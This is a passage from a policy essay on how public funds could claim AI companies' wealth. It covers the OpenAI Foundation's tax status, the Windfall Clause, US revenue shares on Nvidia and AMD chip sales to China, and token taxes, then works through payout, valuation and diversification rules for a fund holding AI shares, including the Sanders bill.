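American tax law restricts charities that control companies, but the main restriction does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. Under a 1969 law, a private foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. Congress set the limit because it feared that wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses while neglecting charity. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess holdings, and then 200% if it still does not sell them. It usually has five years to sell shares it received as a gift.

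The test is based on votes for directors. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board, so it would fail by a wide margin even though it owns only about a fifth of the company. A 2018 exception covers foundations that own all of a company and receive all its profits, as the Newman's Own Foundation does with the food company Newman's Own. The exception would not cover the OpenAI Foundation because OpenAI has outside shareholders.

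The Foundation avoids the limit because it is a public charity, not a private foundation. Many public charities qualify by getting at least a third of their support from the public or government, measured over five years, and some qualify with as little as a tenth. Profits from selling shares do not count as support, but dividends do. If OpenAI paid the Foundation billions in dividends, donations could become too small a share of its support, and the Foundation might have to find another basis for its status or give up control of OpenAI.

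The Foundation's status also exempts it from the rule that private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion a year, many times what the Foundation has paid so far. Experts told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the restructuring could revive worries about misuse of charitable tax exemptions. Congress wrote these rules for charities that hold a business and spend little, and the Foundation currently fits that description better than many private foundations.

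### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Denmark allows foundations to control companies permanently. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk and casts about 77% of the votes. Its purposes under its charter are to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to support science and humanitarian causes. Novo Nordisk pays out about half its profit in dividends, so the foundation can make large grants without selling shares.

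In 2025 the foundation clashed with Novo Nordisk's board. The company had lost ground in weight-loss drugs to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The board wanted to add some new directors while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted wider and faster change. In October the company's chair and six other directors announced they would leave. In November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chaired the foundation, to lead the company's board, a result the foundation could guarantee with its 77% of the votes. The case shows that a charity can use its control decisively, though the foundation used it to restore the company's value rather than sacrifice any of it.

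The Hershey case is closer to the OpenAI Foundation's problem of concentrated wealth. A trust that supports a school for poor children controls the chocolate company Hershey. In 2002 the trust owned 31% of the shares and held 77% of the votes, and more than half its assets were in Hershey stock. The trustees decided to sell the company so that the school would not depend on one business. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news.

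Workers and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, who supervised charities and was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the sale. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that this reversal cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Pennsylvania changed its law to make a future sale harder.

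California has a similar interest in OpenAI. Its agreement praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state, commits OpenAI to keeping both headquarters there, and requires 21 days' notice before either moves. If the Foundation decided that its mission required a much smaller OpenAI, the elected official who protects its charitable purpose would also have voters who wanted the company to grow.

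## Claims on profits or revenue: the Windfall Clause and chip export payments

A public fund can also have a claim on AI companies' profits or revenue without owning shares in them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known plan for sharing profits. Long before it became extremely rich, a company would sign a binding contract to donate a rising share of its profits once they reached a set fraction of world output. The US government has tried to collect a share of revenue from chips that Nvidia and AMD sell to China.

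### How the Windfall Clause would work

The donation depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below only as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its present level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit within this bracket |
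|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $2 trillion in profit in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $800 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, which is about 8.5% of its profit and about $21 for each person in the world. To give every American $1,000, a single company would have to make about $2.8 trillion in profit and donate only to Americans.

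At a profit of $200 billion, the company would owe $0.8 billion. The 1% bracket is mainly meant to get the company used to paying and give the recipients time to learn how to spend the money. Early payments also make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. No company had ever reached the 20% bracket when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, and Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output.

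The brackets apply to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how earnings are divided among companies. If one company earned $11 trillion, it would owe almost $2 trillion. If ten companies earned $1.1 trillion each, they would owe $98 billion between them, although their combined earnings would be the same. The Clause therefore works best if one developer wins nearly the whole market, and would leave the public with little if several very profitable developers competed.

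### Why a company might sign

Signing the Windfall Clause could improve a company's standing with customers, employees and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study which found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. This is relevant to AI companies because their researchers are expensive. A government might also be less inclined to seize a company that had promised to share its profits, and other countries would have a reason to object to a seizure because their citizens would lose money too.

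The promise costs little while huge profits are unlikely and far away. In one of the report's examples, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, the expected cost is $649 million. The expected cost rises quickly as such profits become more likely and closer. By the same method, it would be about $170 billion today for a developer with a 10% chance of owing the same yearly amount from 2036.

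The expected cost also affects whether directors may sign. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows them to make reasonable donations, and its courts have used the limit on tax deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were probably reasonable pay at the time.

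This is a good argument for a startup with a remote chance of enormous profits. It is weaker for OpenAI or Anthropic, which investors now value at more than $1 trillion each because they expect such profits. But both are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom to give up money for a public purpose.

### Enforcing the promise and holding the money

The company would sign its contract with a "distributor", an organization that would receive the donations and could sue if they did not arrive. American courts often enforce pledges to charity even if the donor gets nothing in return. The distributor's case would be stronger if it had acted on the pledge, for example by hiring staff. Shareholders who objected would probably have only three years from the signing to sue, so they could not wait to see whether the windfall came.

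The report sketches several bodies that could distribute the money. One is a fund managed by experts from different countries, who would make grants wherever they expected the money to do the most good. They could not approve grants that mainly helped their own country. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, which could pay out cash or invest for later generations. A third is a fund that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals.

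The expert fund would probably achieve more per dollar, because some health programs help poor people more than the same amount of cash does. But the trust would give each person a legal claim, and people may fight harder to keep a payment they are owed than to keep a grant program in another country.

### Shifted profits, weak enforcement and late payment

A company could try to book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. The contract can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Selling the AI business to an outsider would not help the company much, because the sale price would count as profit.

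Ordinary spending is harder to deal with, because a developer that puts every extra dollar into training larger models may report little profit while becoming more powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for reinvested money to later work, but a real contract would need them.

Enforcement is a more basic problem, since a company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. It could hire the best lawyers, lobby for a change in the law or bribe officials. The report suggests making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. These measures might make a lawsuit fairer, but they would help only if the company obeyed the court's order. The report concedes that the Clause cannot by itself preserve the rule of law.

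The payments might also come too late, because millions of people could lose their jobs before any company earned 1% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the Clause for one extreme scenario and that other policies should handle the rest. That is a fair defense, but it means the Clause could not support a fund in the next few years. OpenAI still spends tens of billions of dollars a year more than it takes in. Anthropic declared a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but Zuckerman notes that many industry watchers suspect this reflects careful accounting ahead of its listing.

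Investors might prefer a competitor that hadn't signed the Windfall Clause. One answer is to have the company donate shares instead of cash and let it sell preferred shares to new investors, who would be paid before the public.

A tax would avoid some of these problems because it would be compulsory. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the Clause as a middle ground between philanthropy and taxation. The Clause's main advantage over a tax is that the money could go to people anywhere, while a US tax would mostly benefit Americans.

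### No known signatory, and the Windfall Trust

No AI developer is publicly known to have signed the Clause. *The intelligence dividend*, a forum post by Jason, says it "has mostly sat on the shelf" since publication. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund is similar in that it would also grow with the company's success. But Anthropic would own the fund, whereas a company that signed the Clause would pay an outside distributor that could sue the company.

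The idea of a trust for everyone has since become an organization, the Windfall Trust. In *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova originally proposed that it hold assets belonging to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, then gradually raise the minimum for everyone. If the $170.8 billion from the earlier example went to the poorest 800 million people, each would get about $214 a year. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the aim as a global safety net against job losses from AI.

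Its recent work is more about advising governments than holding money. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers policymakers a starting point for planning and promises further tools for assessing risks and designing responses. *Brief #12* of its newsletter warns that the Sanders and Trump plans for public stakes raise questions about inequality between countries and about governments' incentives. Both plans would pay only Americans, so the concern about inequality is natural for a group that began with a plan to pay everyone.

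### The US claim on chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of certain chips, including the H20 and AMD's MI308, according to Liberal.gr's *Συμφωνία Nvidia και AMD για απόδοση του 15% των εσόδων*. The payment was a condition of their export licenses, and the administration had not decided how to use the money. The government's claim is on the chipmakers' revenue, not on the revenue of the AI developers who buy their chips.

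Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the deal crazy. He argued that if the chips endangered national security, the government shouldn't allow the sales, and if they didn't, it had no reason to charge for them. A US official replied that the administration did not consider the H20 a threat. That answers the security concern but doesn't explain why the government should charge for the sales.

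The legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the harbor. The 15% payment likewise depended on the value of the sales. A 2018 law on export controls also bars fees for license applications. The government would have a hard time calling the payment a voluntary contribution if a company could not get a license without it. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue, since they would keep 85% of revenue they could not otherwise earn.

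In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, and raised the government's share to 25%. He promised that the money would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers" (HotHardware, *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*), but he did not create a fund for it.

The government then changed the form of the charge. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, new rules in January 2026 required independent testing of the chips in the United States. Nvidia has the chips made abroad, so they have to enter the country for testing, and the government can collect a 25% tariff when they arrive. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so the tariff is much easier to defend. A challenger could still argue that a duty on chips that enter the country only to leave again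 is really an export tax.

The claim has produced little money so far. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Nvidia χάνει έδαφος στην Κίνα*. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips there. If the tariff applied to the full price of every chip, the government would have received $600 million, or less than $2 per American. The government does not appear to have published its actual receipts.

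Even that income may have ended. The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. China had restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. A fund that relied on this money would depend on both US and Chinese trade policy.

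### Taxes on AI use

A government could instead tax the use of AI models, which is fairly easy to measure because developers already count customers' tokens for billing. The plan closest to a public fund comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater, which proposes a 35% tax on tokens that could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. The government would spend the money on shares in leading AI companies and give them directly to citizens, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax" to Fund Citizen Equity Stakes* (2026). Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's investment chiefs, argues that individual ownership would give politicians less control over the benefits.

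If the $600 billion is a yearly figure, each American would get about $1,760 of shares a year, but customers would have to spend around $1.7 trillion a year on AI. Critics reasonably ask whether the purchases would amount to public support for the industry. If developers passed the tax on to customers, the plan would take money from people who use AI and pay it to existing shareholders for their stock. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would make those shareholders give up half their ownership without payment.

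Most other usage taxes would not feed an investment fund. Under H.R. 10044, a House bill from the summer of 2026, large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rose above that. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Representative Greg Casar, the lead sponsor, says in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that charging the higher amount would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

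Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, which he admits would be against his financial interest. A tax at that rate would raise $1,000 for every American only if taxable AI revenue reached about $11 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world output.

In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research has proposed a tax on AI tokens to support the general budget. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports the think tank's warning that Britain would struggle to tax tokens if other countries did not. British companies would pay more for AI than their foreign competitors, and the government would have to keep auditing developers based in the United States and China. The United States would find the audits easier because many of the leading developers are American.

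### Revenue, profit or shares

The table compares a claim on 3% of revenue, a claim on 15% of profit and a 5% shareholding in an imaginary AI developer as it goes through fast growth, a boom and a price war. The developer pays no dividends and issues no new shares. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and profit is before any payment to the fund.

| Stage | Revenue | Profit | Company's value | Yearly cash from 3% of revenue | Yearly cash from 15% of profit | Value of 5% of the shares |
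|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 50 | −10 | 800 | 1.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Boom | 200 | 40 | 2,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Price war | 180 | 5 | 700 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 35 |

Only the revenue claim pays cash from the start. But if the fund sold all its shares during the boom, it would get $100 billion, as much as either of the other claims would pay in 16 years at the boom's rate. The Windfall Clause would pay nothing at any stage, because even the boom's profit is far below $120 billion.

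In the price war, income from the claim on revenue falls by 10%, the shares lose 65% of their value, and income from the claim on profit falls by almost 88%. A broad claim on revenue is therefore the steadiest of the three, though Nvidia's Chinese sales show that income from a claim on one product in one country can stop suddenly. A broad revenue claim also puts the most strain on a struggling company. The developer would owe $5.4 billion in the price war after earning only $5 billion, so it would have to raise prices, cut spending or borrow.

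Companies can reduce reported profit more easily than revenue, because profit depends on how they count costs. But a revenue claim needs a definition of AI revenue. If a search engine uses AI to answer questions and makes money from advertising, someone must decide how much of the advertising revenue counts. A company could also sell AI cheaply to a related business that charges customers the full price, which is why the House bill covers some transactions between affiliated companies. If a fund owns shares instead, the company cannot avoid the claim by moving income between products, but it can still issue more shares or transfer valuable assets to another company.

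O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the Windfall Clause would share the money from advanced AI but leave control of the technology in private hands. A claim on revenue would do the same. A fund without votes may still have a conflict of interest. If citizens' payments came from AI revenue, a government that restricted a popular model would also cut those payments, just as the US government gives up money when it blocks chip sales to China.

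## How much a fund can pay out when its assets are AI shares

A claim on revenue produces cash every year, but a fund that owns shares must decide how much of its wealth to turn into cash. Norway aims to spend 3% of its fund a year, Alaska takes 5% of its fund's average value over a lagged five-year period, and the Sanders bill (S. 4825) would pay 5% of the fund's average value in the current year. The choice of averaging period matters little while markets rise slowly, but it matters more for AI shares, which could easily double and then halve.

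### Four rules in the same boom and crash

Suppose a fund starts with 100, all in AI shares, and the shares return +50%, +50%, −50%, −30% and +50% over five years. The comparison rests on these simplifications:

- The fund makes one payment at the end of each year. It has no running costs and receives no new shares, and its sales do not affect prices. There is no inflation or dilution.
- The current year's average is the midpoint between the fund's value at the start of the year and its value at the end, before the payment. The Sanders bill would average the month-end values.
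- The lagged average works as in Alaska, using the first five of the previous six year-end values. The fund is new, so the example treats it as having been worth 100 in every earlier year.
- The 3% rule uses the value at the start of the year.
- The shares pay dividends of 1% of their value at the start of the year, and the returns above include this cash.

Each cell gives the payment, followed by what remains in the fund. Totals use unrounded figures.

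| Year (return) | 5% of current year's average | 5% of lagged five-year average | 3% of value | Cash dividends only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (+50%) | 6.3 (143.8) | 5.0 (145.0) | 3.0 (147.0) | 1.0 (149.0) |
| 2 (+50%) | 9.0 (206.6) | 5.0 (212.5) | 4.4 (216.1) | 1.5 (222.0) |
| 3 (−50%) | 7.7 (95.6) | 5.5 (100.8) | 6.5 (101.6) | 2.2 (108.8) |
| 4 (−30%) | 4.1 (62.8) | 6.6 (64.0) | 3.0 (68.0) | 1.1 (75.1) |
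| 5 (+50%) | 3.9 (90.3) | 6.6 (89.4) | 2.0 (100.0) | 0.8 (111.8) |
| Total paid | 31.0 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 6.5 |

The lagged average is best for recipients who need a steady income. Their payment never falls, and it is highest in the two years after the crash. Under the Sanders rule, the payment drops by more than half between the second year and the fifth. If the starting 100 stands for the $7 trillion that Sanders expects, the payment falls from about $1,850 per American to about $810.

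The lagged rule's steadier payouts drain the fund faster after the crash. In the fourth year the fund pays out 6.6 from a value of 70.6, or more than 9%. It starts that year worth 5.2 more than the fund under the Sanders rule and ends the fifth year worth 0.9 less. A longer slump would do far more damage. If share prices stayed flat for four years after the fourth year instead of recovering, the fund under the lagged rule would shrink by more than a third, from 64.0 to 40.5, while the fund under the Sanders rule would shrink by less than a fifth.

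Paying out only dividends protects the fund best, but recipients get very little. The 3% rule leaves the fund at its starting value, but payments vary widely, and the largest payment comes at the end of the year in which the shares halve. Norway can reduce this variation because its 3% is a guideline that parliament may exceed in a bad year.

A 5% payout would exceed the fund's growth, even though these returns average 14% a year. With no payouts, the fund would grow only from 100 to 118.1 in five years, or 3.4% a year, because a fund that loses half its value needs a gain of 100% to recover. The more volatile the shares, the larger the gap between the average return and the growth that a fund can safely spend.

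### Singapore's rule and who approves the estimate

Singapore's government may spend up to half of the long-term real return it expects on the net assets of the state investors GIC and Temasek, and of the central bank. If it expects 4% a year after inflation, it may spend up to 2% of those assets that year.

Singapore's older rule, from 2001, counted only actual income such as dividends and interest. The Ministry of Finance explains in *Net Investment Returns Contribution* that such a rule could push managers to favor investments that pay income over those that rise in value, so in 2008 Singapore began to count expected capital gains as well. An AI fund that could pay out only dividends would give its managers the same reason to prefer Nvidia, which pays a dividend, to Anthropic, which does not.

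Before each financial year, the boards of the three institutions propose expected rates of return, and the finance ministry reviews their methods. The country's elected President then consults a council of advisers and decides whether to accept the rates. If the President and the government cannot agree on the rate for an institution, the budget uses that institution's average real return over the past 20 years. After the year ends, the finance minister certifies to the President how much the government took.

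GIC's annualised 20-year real return was 3.4% in March 2026, down from 3.8% a year earlier. In *Drop in GIC’s Annualised Rolling 20-year Real Rate of Return*, a parliamentary reply on behalf of the government, Siow attributes the fall partly to a more cautious investment approach. If the President and the government had disagreed about GIC, the spending limit would have fallen from 1.9% of its net assets to 1.7%. A single bad year therefore has little effect on the percentage that can be spent, but the payout still falls if the assets lose value.

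The expected return would be much harder to estimate for an AI fund. With an expected return of 4%, Singapore's rule would pay 4.4 in the third year of the example above. If the boards raised their estimate to 8% after two years of 50% gains, the rule would pay 8.8 just as the shares halved. The fallback would not help, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has existed for 20 years.

Singapore also subtracts the government's debts from the assets before it calculates the payout. The US government owes far more than $7 trillion, so under the same rule the Sanders fund could not pay out anything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that countries usually set up sovereign wealth funds to invest a surplus.

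Citizens cannot check the payout calculation because Singapore does not publish the full size of its reserves. Louis Chua, an opposition member of parliament, points out that the payout depends on both the assets and the expected return, and his party wants the government to be more open about the reserves. An AI fund could publish both figures because it would have no currency to defend against speculators.

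### The cash gap

Whatever rule a fund uses, it needs cash to make the payment. If it pays out a share *p* of its value and its holdings have a cash yield of *y*, the amount it still has to find is

cash gap = (*p* − *y*) × value of the fund

A $100 billion fund that pays out 5% a year and yields 1% has to find another $4 billion a year. It can sell shares, borrow, or get the money from taxpayers.

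S. 4825 would authorize payments of $350 billion a year from a $7 trillion fund. The best-known dividend payers the bill would cover are Nvidia and the large cloud and internet companies. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together paid $37 billion in dividends in the first nine months of 2026, or about $49 billion a year (Murugaboopathy, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, 2026). Nvidia pays $0.25 per share each quarter (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026). Its profit figures imply roughly 24 billion shares (Fakti, *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*), so its dividends come to about $24 billion a year.

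The six companies therefore pay about $73 billion in dividends, and the fund's half would be about $37 billion, or $108 per American. This is a rough estimate of what the whole fund would receive. It leaves out smaller dividend payers, but it includes all of the six companies' business, while the bill would take half of only the AI part.

Companies also give shareholders cash by buying back shares. At their recent pace, the five large companies would spend about $18 billion on buybacks in a year and Nvidia about $88 billion. Shareholders receive this money only if they sell, so the fund would have to sell shares back to the companies in proportion to its stake. The table compares the Sanders fund with one that owns 5% of the same companies.

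| $ billion a year, except value | 50% fund | 5% fund |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | 7,000 | 700 |
| Payout at 5% | 350 | 35 |
| Dividends received | 37 | 3.7 |
| Cash gap | 313 | 31 |
| Gap left after selling into buybacks | 260 | 26 |

The gap between the payout and the dividends is about 4.5% of the fund's value in both cases, because a smaller stake reduces both in the same proportion. For a fund that held only OpenAI and Anthropic shares, the gap would be the full 5%. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund, for example, would hold about $75 billion of shares at the listing price. Anthropic has not announced a payout rule, but paying out 5% a year would mean selling $3.75 billion of shares, or about 45 million at $83 each. The fund's shares would carry no votes, so it might have to convert them into the listed class or find a private buyer.

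The companies could not easily close the gap by paying higher dividends. Private owners would receive half of every dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the Sanders fund to get $350 billion. The five large companies' operations generated $543 billion in nine months, or a little over $700 billion a year. Over those nine months, the companies spent more than their operations generated on data centers and other investment. They also cut their buybacks by 83% from the year before, so income from buybacks is unreliable too.

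Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that when a reporter asked Sanders what would happen if the companies remained unprofitable, he replied, "We will see what happens." The fund would still need cash to make the payments.

If the fund sold shares, it would gradually lose its votes. Selling 4.5% of its holding every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 32% after ten years. The bill's second tax would not make up for these sales, because it applies only when companies issue new shares. The fund could keep its percentage by selling shares back to the companies during buybacks, in proportion to its stake, but only Nvidia and Microsoft now buy back many shares.

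Borrowing to pay the dividend would preserve the stake, but the public would then be investing in AI shares with borrowed money. Borrowing $313 billion a year for ten years would add more than $3 trillion to the public debt, before interest. The public would come out ahead if AI shares earned more than the interest, but if the shares crashed, taxpayers would still owe the debt, and Sanders's promise that the public can't lose money would no longer hold. Using tax revenue would avoid the debt, but taxpayers would then be paying for nearly nine-tenths of their own dividend.

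### Putting a value on unlisted shares

A percentage payout also needs a reliable value for the fund. Under S. 4825, the Treasury could value unlisted shares at their latest sale price, but Anthropic's share prices before its listing suggest how quickly such a value can become out of date. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, lists the prices investors paid, adjusted for a later share split, as $14.10 a share in late summer 2025, $25.91 in early 2026 and $58.90 in early summer. A fund with 100 million shares would have valued them at $2.6 billion in the spring and $5.9 billion a few months later. A 5% payout would have risen from $130 million to $295 million.

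A fall in value is more dangerous because it can stay hidden. Private companies can often avoid selling shares at a lower price by cutting costs or borrowing, so the last sale price remains the official value. If the shares are worth half that price, a payout of 5% of the fund's official value takes 10% of its actual value. The latest price can also overstate the value of the fund's shares even on the day of the sale, since new investors often get preferred shares that pay out before ordinary ones.

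A small sale can determine the value of a large stake. OpenAI's $11 billion share sale in November covered less than 1% of the company but set its value at $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for. A fund that owned half the company and paid out 5% of its stake's value would have paid $3.75 billion more that year at the higher valuation, although OpenAI's business would have been the same.

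Most of the people involved would welcome a high valuation. It helps the company recruit staff and raise money, and it lets politicians send larger checks. The Sanders tax takes half of the shares whatever they are worth, so the company has no reason to argue for a lower value, as it would if it owed a wealth tax in cash. The Treasury, which would value the unlisted shares, answers to a president who might be seeking votes.

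Having different people propose and approve the figure, as Singapore does, would help. A fund could also use the lower of an independent appraisal and the latest sale price. The safest option is to leave unlisted shares out of the calculation until they have a market price. That would delay payments from the fastest-growing companies, but the fund would never pay out gains that existed only in an appraisal.

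### Selling after a listing

A stock market listing puts a price on a fund's shares, but the fund may not be able to sell many of them for some time. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for a fixed period, called a lock-up, so that they do not flood the market. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its November listing, about 7% of the roughly 13.2 billion that now exist. Under its staggered lock-up, many existing holders may sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December, and about three billion more become available by mid-May 2027 at the latest. The founders and holders of more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to a year to sell some of their shares. A public fund with a 5% stake would probably face the longest restrictions, as the US government did when it agreed not to sell its Intel shares for a year. The fund would need another source of cash to cover at least a year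 of payments.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the expectation of large sales could hurt its share price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The shares reached $115 on their first day but fell to $80.01, below the listing price, within two weeks. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) attributes part of the early fall to fear of sales by employees and directors. But US and Asian stock markets were also falling, and Nvidia's results had disappointed investors, so it is unclear how much the fear of insider sales contributed.

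The Sanders fund would have to sell much more, because it would need to fill a gap of $313 billion every year. That is nearly four times what Anthropic raised in the largest listing on record. If the sales pushed AI share prices down by 4.5%, the fund's remaining shares would lose about as much value as the sales had raised. The drop could be much smaller, since the fund would be selling only about 2% of the companies' total value each year. A 5% fund would sell a tenth as much and could probably do so easily once its shares were listed.

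A published schedule of small sales should lower prices less than one large sale, because buyers would know that the fund was not selling in response to bad news. It would also keep a government from using inside information, for example by selling its shares in a developer before restricting one of the developer's models. Anthropic is dealing with a similar risk by requiring most employees, after two initial opportunities to sell, to set the number of shares, price and date in advance. Many must wait 60 days before the sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

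A fund on a fixed schedule must keep selling in a crash. To raise $4 billion, it has to sell 40 million shares at $100 each but 80 million at $50. Other investors can also see the sales coming and sell first. A cash reserve covering a year or two of payments would let the fund pause sales without cutting payments.

### Protecting the fund from governments

Even a good withdrawal rule is useless if a government can ignore it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) gives the example of Russia, where Putin is draining the National Wealth Fund to pay for the war in Ukraine. The article also complains that Alaska's government siphons money from the state's fund, but this example is weaker because Alaska's 5% limit allows spending on public services.

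The strongest legal protection is a constitutional limit. Singapore amended its constitution in 1991 to create an elected President who could stop a government from squandering the reserves. Tharman, as finance minister, later defended writing fiscal rules into the constitution to bind future governments. But parliament has since loosened the limit, first by counting expected capital gains and then by adding Temasek's assets. A constitutional limit is weaker where the constitution is easier to amend, and Singapore's governing party has long had enough seats to amend it alone.

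S. 4825 has no such lock. An ordinary law would set its 5% limit, so a later Congress could raise it by passing another law. Congress could require a two-thirds vote for any extra withdrawal, but a later majority could repeal that requirement too. Only a constitutional amendment would bind Congress reliably, and it needs two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. Giving a US official the role of Singapore's President would also be difficult, because the US president can probably fire the fund's commissioners and may want the money more than anyone else.

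Cash payments give voters a reason to defend the fund, but not always to protect its future value. Alaskans would notice if the legislature emptied their fund, yet some of their politicians campaign for larger dividends now. A supermajority rule would restrain those politicians, but it could also block spending in an emergency. In the new Senate, a party with 54 seats would need 13 more votes to reach two-thirds, and those 13 senators could demand major concessions in return.

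An AI fund needs an emergency rule because people may want the most money when AI suddenly replaces their jobs. Whether the fund can afford to pay more then depends on what has happened to AI companies. If they are replacing workers profitably, the fund is probably growing, and a lagged average holds back money the fund could safely pay. In the second year of the example, the lagged rule pays 5.0 when the fund is worth 217.5. Paying 5% of the current value instead would give people 10.9 and still leave more than twice what the fund started with. A law could trigger this increase when unemployment passes a set level, much as H.R. 10044 would raise its token tax.

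If the job losses come from a collapse of the AI boom, the same trigger would do harm, because the lagged rule already pays out more than 9% of the fund in the fourth year. A ceiling of 7% of current value would cut that year's payment from 6.6 to 4.9, and the government could borrow to help the unemployed. Unemployment would rise in both emergencies, so the trigger should also require that the fund be worth more than its five-year average.

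The cost of an extra withdrawal depends heavily on its timing. Taking an extra 10 at the end of the second year, just before the crash, would leave the fund about 5 smaller at the end of the fifth year, ignoring any effect on later payouts. Taking the same 10 at the end of the fourth year would leave it 15 smaller, because the fund would have sold shares just before they rose by half.

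## How much a fund should keep in AI companies

A withdrawal rule can spread the effects of a crash over several years, but the size of the loss depends on what the fund owns. A fund that starts with only AI shares can keep them or sell some and buy other assets. Selling some makes the fund safer and may make it grow faster, but keeping them all may let it pay citizens more in the years when they lose jobs to AI.

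### How volatility slows growth

Volatility measures how far yearly returns usually stray from their average. A fund worth 100 that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next ends at 75, although its average return is zero. With a gain and a loss of 20%, it ends at 96. A common approximation for this effect is

*g* = *m* − *s*²/2

where *g* is long-run yearly growth, *m* is the average yearly return and *s* is the volatility. The square of the volatility is the variance, so growth equals the average return minus half the variance.

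Suppose two portfolios each return 10% a year on average. At 20% volatility, fairly normal for a broad share index, growth is 0.10 − 0.04/2, or 8% a year, and 100 becomes about 466 after 20 years. At 50% volatility, more like a single fast-growing company, growth is 0.10 − 0.25/2, or −2.5% a year, and 100 shrinks to about 60. The more volatile portfolio would need an average return of 20.5% to grow as fast as the other.

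A fund that mixes AI shares with other assets is less volatile than one that holds only AI shares. The table uses an assumed return of 14% a year after inflation and volatility of 50% for AI shares, and 7% and 15% for other assets. The assumed correlation between the two is 0.5, which means they often rise and fall together, but not always.

| Part of the fund in AI | Average return | Volatility | Long-run growth |
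|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.0% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 29% | 6.2% |
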